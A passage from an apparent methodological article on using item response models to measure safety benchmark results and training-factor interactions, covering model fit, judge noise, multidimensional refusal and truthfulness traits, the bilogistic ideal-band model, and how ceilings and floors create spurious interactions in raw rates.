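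### One to four parameters per prompt

With so few models, it is a fair question whether each prompt should have its own discrimination at all. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the Rasch model (1PL), the 2PL and two richer versions on each benchmark. The 3PL adds a floor c to the 2PL curve:

P(safe) = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

The floor represents lucky guesses on an exam, but for safety prompts it could represent a lenient judge that scores some unsafe replies as safe. The 4PL also adds an upper limit below 100% for prompts on which even the most cautious model sometimes gets a 0.

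A model with more parameters always fits at least as well at its optimum, so the comparison has to allow for the extra parameters. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether 2 ln L, twice the log-likelihood, improves by more than chance would produce. AIC and BIC instead add a penalty for each parameter, 2 for AIC and ln n for BIC. Here n is the number of evaluated models, about 170, so the BIC penalty is about 5.1.

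The methods disagree about the 1PL. The likelihood-ratio test rejects it on all eight benchmarks, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and AIC also favours the 2PL everywhere. BIC favours the 1PL on seven of the eight. The last column below, calculated from the reported AIC values, explains why:

| Benchmark | AIC advantage of 2PL over 1PL | BIC advantage of 2PL over 1PL | Gain in 2 ln L per added parameter |
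|---|---|---|---|
| Health-ORSC | 748 | 125 | 5.8 |
| SORRY-Bench | 1,088 | −280 | 4.5 |
| HarmBench | 615 | −304 | 4.1 |
| AdvBench | 1,005 | −632 | 3.9 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 903 | −1,560 | 3.1 |
| AHB (adversarial humanities prompts) | 578 | −1,539 | 2.9 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 787 | −3,319 | 2.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 460 | −2,089 | 2.6 |

Each discrimination parameter improves the fit by more than 2 but usually by less than 5.1. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to its heavy penalty and keep the 2PL because the fitted discriminations vary tenfold. That spread is weaker evidence than it looks, since their own split-half test shows that, without priors, noise produces much of the spread among the highest discriminations. The tiny p-values also call for caution, because their reference distribution assumes many more respondents than parameters, while the 2PL adds up to 1,317 parameters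 for about 170 respondents.

Prompts probably differ in discrimination, but 170 models are too few to estimate each prompt's discrimination well. A hierarchical model is better than choosing between separate estimates and a single shared value. If the data show little spread in discrimination, it pulls the estimates towards a common value and approaches the Rasch model, which some psychometricians prefer on principle.

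The evidence on floors and upper limits is weaker. The 3PL improved AIC only on HarmBench, where the researchers suspect a lenient judge. The 4PL never improved it, and on several benchmarks its likelihood was lower than the 3PL's, which can't happen at a true optimum. On AdvBench and OR-Bench-Hard, the 3PL's AIC was worse than the 2PL's by more than the penalty for its extra parameters, so its likelihood must also have been lower. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the software could not estimate floors and upper limits from so few models, and it doesn't rule them out on the benchmarks other than HarmBench.

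### Noise in the scores

Both safety calibrations use one score per model and prompt. Even at temperature zero, hosted models' replies vary between runs, partly because providers route requests differently. To measure this variation, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected replies again from 16 hosted models. On Do-Not-Answer, which a trained classifier scores, a model's score changed on a median of 2.8% of prompts. On TruthfulQA, the median was 25%. The TruthfulQA judge measures how similar a reply is to reference answers and applies a threshold, so a small change in wording can flip the score.

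If every run flipped scores independently at the same rate, those figures would correspond to about 1.4% and 15% of scores per run. Random flips at 15% would compress every prompt's true curve into the range 15% to 85%. The 2PL curve always runs from 0 to 100%, so it can only approximate the compressed curve by having a lower discrimination.

Judge error is especially harmful near a ceiling. Suppose one model replies safely 99% of the time and another 99.8%, a difference of 1.6 logits. If the judge marks 2% of safe replies as unsafe, the observed rates are 97.0% and 97.8%, and the difference shrinks to 0.3 logits. These errors cap the observed rate at 98%, and neither the logit nor the 2PL removes that cap. In a study of the interaction between two training factors, the cell with both factors can therefore look too low even on an unbounded scale.

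Querying each model several times and averaging the scores can reduce noise, but Takayama and Shimizu point out that this adds no independent respondents. It may not add much information about the trait either. If a model had a 73% chance of replying safely to a prompt, independently on each run, its scores would differ between two runs 39% of the time. A self-disagreement rate of 2.8% is far lower. Unless nearly all the prompts have chances close to 0 or 100%, much of what the 2PL treats as chance is a stable quirk of a particular model on a particular prompt, which averaging repeated queries won't remove.

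Richer scores are another option when the items are multiple-choice. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) fits the probabilities that each language model assigns to the answer options, and it obtained useful item parameters from only five models. Most safety prompts call for free text, though, so they have no fixed options to compare.

Hosted models can also change while keeping the same name. For one of the 16 models, replies disagreed with those from two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA prompts, although the researchers expected 2.0% based on repeated runs.

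### Calibrating for a training experiment

A factorial training experiment is much smaller than any of these calibrations. Four cells with three training runs each, all from different random seeds, give 12 models. Fitting a 2PL to HarmBench's 400 prompts would mean estimating 800 item parameters, two per prompt, with only 12 replies to each prompt. If each reply were safe with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, more than half of the prompts would get a safe reply from every model. Runs from the same cell are also very similar, so the effective number of respondents is closer to four than to 12.

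The item parameters must therefore come mostly from other models. The simplest procedure has three steps:

1. Calibrate the prompts on a large outside set of models, with priors, and then freeze the difficulties and discriminations.
2. Run the 12 experimental models on the same prompts with the same judge and settings.
3. Estimate a trait for each experimental model from the frozen parameters.

Calibrating the scale with few models and many prompts works because the precision of each model's trait estimate depends on the number of prompts. If the discriminations are around 1 and the average of P(1 − P) is 0.15, 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.13.

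That figure leaves out the calibration error. All 12 models share the same frozen parameters, so additional seeds do not average this error out. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* estimates it with the bootstrap, recalibrating many times on resampled data to see how far the parameters move. In a training experiment, the researcher could resample the outside models, preferably by whole families, and recompute the interaction each time.

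The prior on the traits also needs care, because it can create an apparent interaction. Suppose the four cells have true traits of 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the interaction is exactly zero, and each model answers 300 prompts, 100 each at difficulties −2, 0 and 2. If the models' scores match their expected values, a standard normal prior lowers the posterior modes of the middle cells by 0.05 and that of the highest cell by 0.27. The shrinkage is larger at the top because most prompts are too easy there to provide much information. The prior alone therefore produces an apparent interaction of about −0.2, which has the same sign as a ceiling effect. A wider prior, centred on the experimental models, would reduce this error.

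The other procedure is to fit the outside models and the experiment together in a hierarchical model. Each experimental model's trait then gets its own equation:

θ = μ + αA + βB + γAB + u

A and B are each 1 if their factor is present and 0 otherwise, u is the deviation of the individual training run, and γ is the interaction. The uncertainty in the item parameters carries through to γ automatically, and the experimental models no longer share a prior centred on the outside ones. In simulations by König and colleagues, hierarchical fits gave nearly unbiased item parameters with as few as 50 simulated students, who had independent traits and took tests of 25 or 50 questions. The result supports pooling information across items, but it does not show that 12 related models would be enough on their own.

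### Linking through shared prompts

The prompts a developer cares about are often not all in one calibrated set. Prompts that two sets share, called *anchors*, let a researcher convert between their scales. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −1.5, −1 and −0.5 on the new one. The conversion is old = 2 × new + 2. A model at 0.2 on the new scale is at 2.4 on the old one, and an interaction of 0.3 doubles to 0.6.

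The link can also be indirect. The simulation in *Accounting for item calibration error* divides 300 items into 20 clusters and gives each respondent only two clusters. Neighbouring test forms share a cluster, and this chain of overlaps puts all the items on one scale.

Shared models can link two sets of results, as shared prompts can. Takayama and Shimizu used 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards to connect 6,465 models found only on the first with 57 found only on the second. The questions were the same, but the first leaderboard recorded the probability of the correct answer and the second recorded only whether the answer was right. The 22 models tended to get higher trait estimates from the second leaderboard's scores, but the size and even direction of the difference varied by model and subject. An anchor prompt therefore links two sets of results only if both use the same scoring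 rule. A shift from a new judge would cancel out of an interaction if it were uniform, but not if it differed between the four cells.

Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters depend on the models used to estimate them. This matters most for frozen parameters, because the outside models are finished chat assistants. Half the cells in a training experiment may lack a safety step that all of those assistants went through. A prompt that is easy for the assistants because they all learned to refuse it could be hard for models in those cells. One check is to recalibrate without each developer's models in turn, then with only models that resemble the experimental ones, and see whether the interaction keeps its sign and rough size.

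## One safety trait or several

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate scale to each of their eight benchmarks, so a training experiment that used all eight would produce eight estimates of the interaction. A single θ for safe behaviour would be more convenient, but it makes sense only if the benchmarks measure the same trait.

### Eight scales, at least two traits

To check this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the trait estimates of the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved factors that would explain why the eight estimates correlate. Each benchmark has a *loading* on each factor, a weight that can be positive or negative.

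One factor explains 47% of the variance in the traits, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. The one-factor solution fits badly, with an RMSEA (a measure of misfit that should be below 0.06) of 0.32. Whether two factors are enough depends on the criterion. The comparative fit index, which measures the improvement over a model with unrelated benchmarks, is 0.88 for two factors and 0.97 for three, and by convention it should exceed 0.95. *Parallel analysis* keeps a factor only if it is stronger than the corresponding factor in random data. One version keeps three factors and another keeps two. The RMSEA stays above the conventional threshold with any number of factors. The researchers therefore regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion and use three factors to describe the data.

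| Factor | Benchmarks | How the replies are scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard with the opposite sign | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity measure; trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for stock refusal phrases |

The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench traits correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones that look harmful. A single trait with opposite signs on the two kinds of benchmark could produce these negative correlations, so they are not by themselves evidence for a second trait. Truthfulness is better evidence, because its correlation with refusal strictness is only 0.01. Contextual harm is less distinct, correlating with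 refusal strictness at 0.65.

The names of the factors are less certain than their number. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, yet it groups with TruthfulQA. AdvBench also tests refusal of harmful requests, but it groups with the health prompts in Health-ORSC rather than with HarmBench. The grouping may instead come from the scoring, because the three groups in the table coincide with three scoring methods. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks scored by searching for refusal phrases, so "contextual harm" may partly reflect how often a model uses those phrases. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would test this. The factor also depends heavily on one moderate correlation, 0.58, between its two benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the loadings, not validated constructs.

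This analysis assumes a single θ for each benchmark, so it can't detect several traits within one. A benchmark may well involve more than one trait. Stewart and colleagues predicted hidden HarmBench scores better with separate traits for three kinds of prompt than with a single trait.

The factors also describe how finished models differ from one another, and training a model may not change its scores in the same pattern. If a developer adds harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, to a dataset of refusals, the new model might improve on both HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, even though scores on the two are negatively correlated across existing models.

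### Several traits in one item response model

A *multidimensional* item response model estimates the traits directly from the replies instead of fitting a scale to each benchmark first. With two traits, the chance of a safe reply is

P(safe) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

Each prompt has a discrimination for each trait, and the intercept d replaces the difficulty. A high value on one trait can make up for a low value on the other. For a prompt with a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.5 and d = 0, a model at θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = −2 has a 73% chance of replying safely, and so does a model at θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 2.

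Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this model, with one to four traits, to the 134 models' replies to 5,055 items. They allowed negative discriminations, so a single trait could account for the opposition between benchmarks. In the one-trait fit, the average loading is 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard.

To choose the number of traits, they repeatedly calibrated the items on four fifths of the models and calculated how probable the replies of the remaining fifth were. The third column below converts their log-likelihoods into an average (geometric mean) probability per reply:

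| Traits | Gain in held-out log-likelihood | Average probability of a held-out reply | BIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | 14,718 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | 6,794 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | 2,286 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

The two-trait model has the best BIC. Held-out likelihood keeps rising as traits are added, but the fourth adds much less than the second or third. A single trait is clearly worse on both criteria, though the gain per reply is small. The second trait raises the average probability by only 1.4 percentage points, and the log-likelihood improves by thousands because there are 677,370 replies. A single trait can therefore predict most replies about as well as two can and still be a poor basis for measuring an interaction, which depends on small systematic differences between four models.

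The four-trait model estimates about 25,000 parameters from only 134 respondents, so its details are unreliable. With more than one trait, the axes are also arbitrary, because rotating them changes every θ and every discrimination but leaves all the probabilities the same.

The choice of axes affects what an interaction on one of several traits means. Suppose two training factors have an interaction of 1 on the first trait and 0 on the second. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the interaction a size of 0.71 on both. A claim that two factors interact in their effect on truthfulness but not on strictness therefore depends on how the researcher fixed the axes. If the factors don't interact on any trait, rotation doesn't change that result, because an interaction of zero on every trait stays zero. Using a separate scale for each benchmark avoids the problem, since the benchmark defines the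 axis.

### Averages of opposed benchmarks

Many evaluations average benchmarks without modeling the traits behind them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how coherent such averages are. They picked 25 items adaptively and compared the resulting ranking of held-out models with the ranking by the full average. For the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the rank correlation was 0.79. It rose to 0.96 when they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard so that a refusal counted as a 1 on all three benchmarks.

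The correlations between the benchmarks explain the difference. If the three traits each have a variance of 1, their plain average has a variance of only 0.21, because a strict model's low score on the third offsets its high scores on the first two. Reversing the third trait raises the variance to 0.85. This doubles the standard deviation across models from 0.46 to 0.92, which makes them easier to rank from a few items.

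The average of all eight benchmarks improved in the same way. With 25 random items, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any of the researchers' methods for choosing items achieved.

The reversed average is easier to measure, but it reflects strictness and shouldn't serve as a safety score, because a model that refuses every request would get the top mark. The plain average over harmful and harmless prompts penalises blanket refusal and may be what a developer cares about. However, it depends on a judgement about how many wrongful refusals are worth accepting to prevent one harm, and a θ estimated from the mixed prompts does not correspond to a single tendency of the model.

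Measuring the three factors separately takes few items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each factor. On held-out models, the tests reproduced the rankings with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Randomly chosen items gave correlations of 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection mattered mainly for truthfulness.

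### Hits, false alarms and false interactions

Psychologists face the same problem in memory research. In a recognition test, participants see words they have studied (old) mixed with words they haven't (new), and say which are old. Calling an old word old is a *hit*, and calling a new word old is a *false alarm*. Both rates depend on *sensitivity* (how well the person can tell old words from new ones) and *response bias* (how readily the person says "old"). *Interaction effects on common measures of sensitivity* (Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues, 2018) studies how this dependence affects interactions.

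For a language model, refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. Sensitivity is how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request, and response bias is its strictness. If a benchmark has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and h and f are the refusal rates on each, the raw rate is

raw rate = ½h + ½(1 − f) = ½(h − f) + ½

Rhodes and colleagues give the same formula for the proportion of correct answers in a recognition test. The interaction in the raw rate is therefore half the interaction in h minus half the interaction in f, and a change in strictness alone can produce it.

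Take two training factors that each make a model stricter and do nothing else. Each raises the logit of refusal by 2, on harmful and harmless prompts alike, and the effects simply add up. With invented starting values:

| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 50% | 2% | 74% |
| A only | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| B only | 88% | 12% | 88% |
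| Both | 98% | 50% | 74% |

The logit of refusal rises by 2 with each factor added, for both harmful and harmless prompts, so the interaction in logits is zero. The refusal logits for the two types of prompt always stay 4 apart, so the model's sensitivity doesn't change. On the raw rate, however, each factor helps by itself and the combination is no better than the baseline. This gives an interaction of −28 points, which could mislead a developer into concluding that the two methods conflict.

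A single-trait item response model doesn't solve the problem, because its unbounded scale can correct for a ceiling but can't separate two traits that the scoring has already combined. If all the prompts have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, θ is the logit of the raw rate. In that case, θ is 1.05 for the first and last models and 2.0 for the other two, so the interaction on the latent scale is −1.9.

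Rhodes and colleagues simulated experiments with two groups of people and two conditions, and produced such false interactions from differences in response bias alone, with no real effect on sensitivity. The usual correction is to calculate d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It works if the evidence for old and new words follows two normal distributions with equal variance. When the researchers instead simulated people who either recognised a word for certain or guessed, and bias differed widely, d′ showed a significant interaction in about 20% of experiments instead of the 5% the test should allow. Collecting more data makes such errors more common because the analysis estimates the wrong pattern more precisely.

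Strictness probably accounts for most of the differences between current models' refusal scores. If models differed only in strictness, their traits on harmful and harmless prompts would correlate at −1, and if they differed only in sensitivity, at +1. The observed correlations are around −0.7. Assuming that strictness and sensitivity are independent across models and affect both traits equally, this would correspond to 85% of the variance coming from strictness and 15% from sensitivity. (Measurement noise and differences between the benchmarks blur this estimate.)

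A training experiment should therefore estimate the interaction separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Adding the two interactions gives the interaction in sensitivity only if both scales have the same unit. The separate fits by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't guarantee a shared unit, because each fit defines its unit by the spread of the models on its own benchmark.

### Traits with an ideal band

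Another approach keeps strictness as a single trait and lets the prompts set limits on it. A harmful request sets a lower limit, below which a model is too lenient to refuse, and a harmless look-alike sets an upper limit, above which a model is too strict to help. The *bilogistic model* of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues allows an item to have both limits. The range between them is the ideal band:

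P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − b_lower)) · σ(a′(b_upper − θ))

Both the height A and the slope a′ depend on r, half the width of the band:

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1/σ(a′r)²

Without these adjustments, a narrow band would have a low peak. For a = 1 and r = 0.5, even a model exactly in the middle would succeed only 39% of the time. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate why this is wrong with an agent choosing between a red and a blue pot of money. If the red pot holds $100, a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice when the blue pot holds $101, but it takes a strong preference when the blue pot holds $200. The $101 item has a narrower band, but an agent with no colour preference should get both right. With the adjustments, the chance of success in the middle is always 100%. At either limit it stays close to 50%, as in the 2PL, and for a = 1 it never exceeds 57%.

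As the band widens, a′ approaches a and A approaches 1, so the formula still reduces to the 2PL when the upper limit goes to infinity.

For an item with a band from −3 to 1 and a = 1, the chances of success are:

| θ | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 4% | 54% | 100% | 54% | 4% |

Suppose the baseline model is at θ = −3 and two training factors each raise θ by 2. The success rate on this item is 54% for the baseline, 100% with either factor alone and 54% with both. The interaction in the raw rate is below −90 points, although the effects on θ add up exactly. Each factor raises the success rate on its own but lowers it when added to the other, a reversal that a ceiling effect wouldn't produce. Estimating θ would remove the interaction, but only with items whose bands differ, because models at −3 and 1 have the same success rate on this item.

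A single trait with limits on both sides still can't describe a gain in sensitivity. If harmful requests have only lower limits and harmless ones only upper limits, any change in θ improves replies to one kind of request and worsens replies to the other. Describing a training method that improves both requires a second trait.

### Experiments with prompted propensities

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their model on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. For each propensity, they created about 350 multiple-choice items, which they made easy so that mistakes would reflect the propensity rather than a lack of capability. Each item has three options. Two attract models with opposite biases, and the third is a poor choice for any model.

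The researchers ran twelve language models, ten open ones from six families plus GPT-4o and o1, with seven system prompts that asked for biases ranging from −3 to +3. For example, the prompt for strong risk aversion told the model to take the safer option unless the risky one was worth more than twice as much or the safe one meant a significant guaranteed loss. They then estimated θ for each prompt from the items' annotated bands.

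The estimated θ had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the level requested in the prompt in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. This shows that the method can recover a bias that a prompt describes explicitly. The experiment did not vary training, and biases that come from training may be less consistent.

Extraversion was the weakest case, with a correlation of 0.12 for Nemotron and 0.60 for GPT-4o. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues interpret this as resistance to the prompts, but their detailed results point to a problem with the estimates. When the prompt asked Nemotron to be extremely introverted, its estimated θ was +2.74, which is strongly extraverted. Excluding that level would raise the correlation to 0.90 for Nemotron and 0.99 for GPT-4o. A likely reason is that, with a hill-shaped curve, a model that fails almost every item could be either far above the bands or far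 below them, and the fit may have put it on the wrong side.

Other estimates were barely identified. When o1 was prompted to be extremely cautious about answering, its estimated ultracrepidarianism was −13.68, with a standard error of 393. Without a prompt, its apparent introversion (−0.94) had a standard error of 1.96. In a factorial experiment, one estimate on the wrong side of the scale would dominate the interaction. Researchers who use the bilogistic model should therefore plot the whole likelihood for each model rather than rely on whichever peak the optimiser finds.

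The second part of the study tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model answers correctly. The researchers compared two random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. The baseline forest received 18 ratings of the capabilities each question demands, and the other received the same ratings plus the propensity bands. The researchers scored both by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing.

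On 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, adding the band for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on the system prompt. The researchers also used six existing benchmarks that nobody had designed around propensities, including law-school and civil-service exams:

| Test data | Average gain in AUROC | p-value | Models that improved |
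|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same benchmarks | 0.0015 | 0.38 | 8 of 12 |
| A benchmark left out of training | 0.0190 | 0.0068 | 10 of 12 |

The gain on unfamiliar benchmarks is small but fairly consistent. It supports the annotated bands more directly than it supports the θ estimates, because the forests received each question's bands but not the model's estimated propensity.

Both limits of the band contributed to the prediction. On the reading questions, replacing the band with its midpoint lowered the AUROC by 0.009 to 0.017, a statistically significant drop in five of six comparisons. A question that requires exact neutrality has the same midpoint as one to which the propensity is irrelevant, even though the first has the narrowest possible band and the second has the widest.

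### A battery of 28 propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released in October 2026, extends the approach from four propensities to 28. They fall into five groups: survival (such as risk aversion), needs, personality, social influence (such as cooperativeness and Machiavellianism) and values. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 multiple-choice items, each with an intended band. GPT-5.1 then used the rubric to estimate each item's band without being given the intended one.

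The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the items, and both limits were within one level for 83.2%. The errors were systematic. GPT-5.1 tended to extend bands that ended at 0 and shorten the longest ones, which would distort distances on the θ scale as well as add noise. Exact agreement ranged from 62% for cooperativeness to 6% for psychopathy. Both models worked from the same rubrics, so even perfect agreement would show only that the annotations are consistent. The researchers acknowledge that there is no ground truth.

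Every intended band starts at one end of the scale, running either up from −3 or down from +3. Each item therefore tests for either too much or too little of a propensity, never both, and an ordinary rising or falling logistic could describe most of its response curve. Together, the items can still locate a model from both sides, but none is designed to test the hill-shaped curve that distinguishes the bilogistic model from the 2PL.

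The release includes no θ estimates for any AI system. None of the 28 propensities is a tendency to refuse harmful requests, so applying the method to refusal strictness would require a new rubric and annotated limits for both harmful and harmless prompts.

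## How ceilings and floors create and hide interactions in raw rates

Even if all the prompts in a benchmark measure the same trait, the raw rates can show an interaction between two training factors that is absent from the trait. Suppose a baseline model has θ = 0, and factors A and B each add 2 logits. The four models are then at 0, 2, 2 and 4, and the latent interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. If every prompt has a discrimination of 1, the expected rates of safe replies depend only on the prompts' difficulty:

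| Difficulty b | Neither factor | A only | B only | Both | Interaction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.97% | −1 |
| −1 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | −18 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% | −28 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 50.0% | +28 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.8% | +1 |

On prompts of difficulty −1, factor A raises the rate by 22 points without B but by only 4 points with B, so the factors look largely redundant. On prompts of difficulty 4, A raises the rate by 10 points without B and by 38 with B, so they seem to reinforce each other strongly. At difficulty 2 they look independent. The four models are the same in every row, so the choice of prompts alone determines the sign of the apparent interaction.

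The interaction on a mixed benchmark is the average of the interactions on its prompts. If 61% of the prompts had difficulty −1 and 39% had difficulty 4, the interaction created by the ceiling on the easy prompts would cancel the one created by the floor on the hard prompts, and the overall interaction would be zero.

In the first and last rows, the interaction is small because the rates hardly move, but it is still large relative to the effects of the factors. At difficulty −4, factor A adds 1.6 percentage points without B and 0.2 with it, so B appears to make A almost useless.

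### Interactions that raw rates hide

Raw rates can also hide an interaction. Suppose the rates are 50% for the baseline, 70% with either factor and 90% with both. Each factor adds 20 points whether or not the other is present, so the raw interaction is zero. The corresponding odds are 1, 2.33, 2.33 and 9. Factor A multiplies the odds by 2.33 without B and by 3.86 with it, which gives an interaction of +0.50 logits. If the effects were additive in logits, the model with both factors would have reached only 84%.

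None of these rates is close to 0 or 100%. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) treats ceilings and floors as one symptom of a more general problem, which arises whenever two scales have a curved relationship. It gives the example of a 100 km drive, where speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only 14. Equal increases in speed save unequal amounts of time, even though neither scale has a ceiling near these values.

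A ceiling can also make a real interaction almost invisible. Suppose the two factors in the running example reinforce each other, so that the model with both is at θ = 5 instead of 4. On prompts of difficulty −1, its safe rate would be 99.8% instead of 99.3%, and the raw interaction would be −17.7 points instead of −18.1. Either way, the factors would look redundant to the developer. Prompts of difficulty 4 would separate the two cases, with a raw interaction of +51 points if the factors reinforce each other and +28 if they don't.

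Floors cause the same problem in memory research. In *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, one group of 20 participants studied the material only twice, and 9 of them recalled nothing a week later. The researchers acknowledge that this floor might have hidden faster forgetting in that group, because scores of zero could not fall further.

### Where the product term comes from

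Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, explain algebraically how the logistic curve turns two separate effects into an interaction. Suppose that the logit of a safe reply is

u = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z

where x and z are the two factors and there is no product term. The Taylor series of the logistic function around zero begins

σ(u) = 1/2 + u/4 − u³/48 + …

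Expanding the cube gives, among other terms, 6β₀β₁β₂xz, which becomes −(1/8)β₀β₁β₂xz when multiplied by −1/48. The rate of safe replies therefore contains a product of the two factors although the logit does not, and this product will appear as an interaction in a linear model of the rate.

The sign of the interaction term depends on the intercept β₀. If most replies are safe, β₀ is positive and two helpful factors appear redundant, whereas if safe replies are rare, the factors appear to reinforce each other. Both patterns reverse if one factor helps and the other hurts.

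The formula assumes that x and z are centred on zero. For a 2 × 2 experiment, this means coding each factor as −½ when absent and +½ when present, so that β₀ is the midpoint of the four models' logits. In the running example, the midpoint is 3 on prompts of difficulty −1, 0 at difficulty 2 and −2 at difficulty 4, so the term is negative, zero and positive respectively, as in the table.

It does not give the right size, however. For difficulty −1 it comes to −(1/8) × 3 × 2 × 2 = −1.5, or −150 percentage points, which is impossible. The series starts from a logit of zero and is accurate only near there. Expanding around the midpoint instead gives a much better approximation:

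raw interaction ≈ β₁β₂ · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

Here p is the safe rate at the midpoint. The formula predicts −16, 0 and +32 points for the three difficulties, and the exact values are −18, 0 and +28.

The factor p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) measures how sharply the logistic curve bends. Its absolute value is largest at p = 21% and p = 79%. When the effects are small, raw rates therefore distort the interaction most, in percentage points, on benchmarks where models score about 79%, a level few people would call saturated.

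### Simulations with no true interaction

To measure how often this leads to wrong conclusions, Domingue and colleagues simulated data with no interaction. They drew two independent, normally distributed predictors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated yes-or-no outcomes from a logistic curve. Each dataset had between 250 and 1,000 observations. They simulated 10,000 datasets for each combination of settings and analysed each one with both an ordinary linear regression on the zeros and ones and a logistic regression.

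When both effects were 1, the linear model's interaction estimates were unbiased at an intercept of β₀ = 0 but heavily biased around β₀ = 2, where an observation with average predictors has an 88% chance of an outcome of 1. The bias shrank at very large intercepts, where almost every outcome was the same. The size of the bias did not depend on the number of observations.

The linear model's false positive rate stayed within the conventional 5% threshold at β₀ = 0 but exceeded it at β₀ = 2 for every sample size, and by more in larger samples. Logistic regression stayed within 5% throughout. When both effects were 1, raw rates above 75% caused excess false positives in the linear model at all sample sizes, and in large samples raw rates not far above 50% were enough. When the effects were 0.25 and 0.75, small samples produced fewer excess false positives whatever the raw rate. Because the results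 depend so much on such details, Domingue and colleagues give no rule of thumb for when a linear model is safe, and recommend using a suitable curve such as the logistic from the start.

As with the false interactions from response bias, more data makes the problem worse. In the running example, the raw interaction on prompts of difficulty −1 is −18 points however many prompts the models answer. If the replies are independent, the chance that a test at the 5% level finds this interaction significant is approximately:

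| Prompts answered by each model | Standard error in points | Chance of a significant interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.8 | 39% |
| 50 | 7.7 | 66% |
| 100 | 5.4 | 92% |
| 400 | 2.7 | over 99.9% |

A benchmark with 400 prompts, like HarmBench, would almost guarantee the finding. Domingue and colleagues point out that standard errors that allow for unequal noise would not help, because the estimate itself is wrong.

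The 18-point shortfall in raw rates is real, and the developer would find it again on new prompts of the same difficulty. It is a false positive only if the developer concludes from it that one factor weakens the other's effect on the model's propensity.

Domingue and colleagues describe a study by Coleman and coauthors (2020) in which linear and logistic models disagreed about whether exposure to trauma changes the link between genetic risk and major depression. In the linear model, the link was much steeper for people with trauma, and the interaction was significant. In the logistic model, the lines for the two groups were parallel, and the interaction was not significant. Fewer than half of people have depression, so the linear model's positive interaction has the sign that the Taylor argument predicts near a floor.

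#### Scores that stop at a limit

A second set of simulations covers outcomes with a hard limit, which statisticians call *censored*. A judge's average harmfulness grade can behave this way if the judge gives nearly every reply the best grade on a scale from 1 to 5. For an example without noise, take the four trait values 0, 2, 2 and 4, which have an interaction of 0. A scale that can't go above 3 records them as 0, 2, 2 and 3, so the interaction becomes −1. A scale that can't go below 1 records them as 1, 2, 2 and 4, so the interaction becomes +1.

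Domingue and colleagues simulated a normally distributed outcome with two effects of 1 and no interaction, and replaced every value below a floor with the floor. The linear model again produced false interactions. The bias grew as the floor rose, and false positives were far too common even in modest samples where the floor affected few observations. They call the error rate catastrophic for a floor at −1, which would replace about 28% of the values in their set-up.

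The *Tobit model*, which the economist James Tobin introduced in 1958, corrects this problem by treating a value at the floor as "this low or lower." It restored the false-positive rate to 5% at every sample size.

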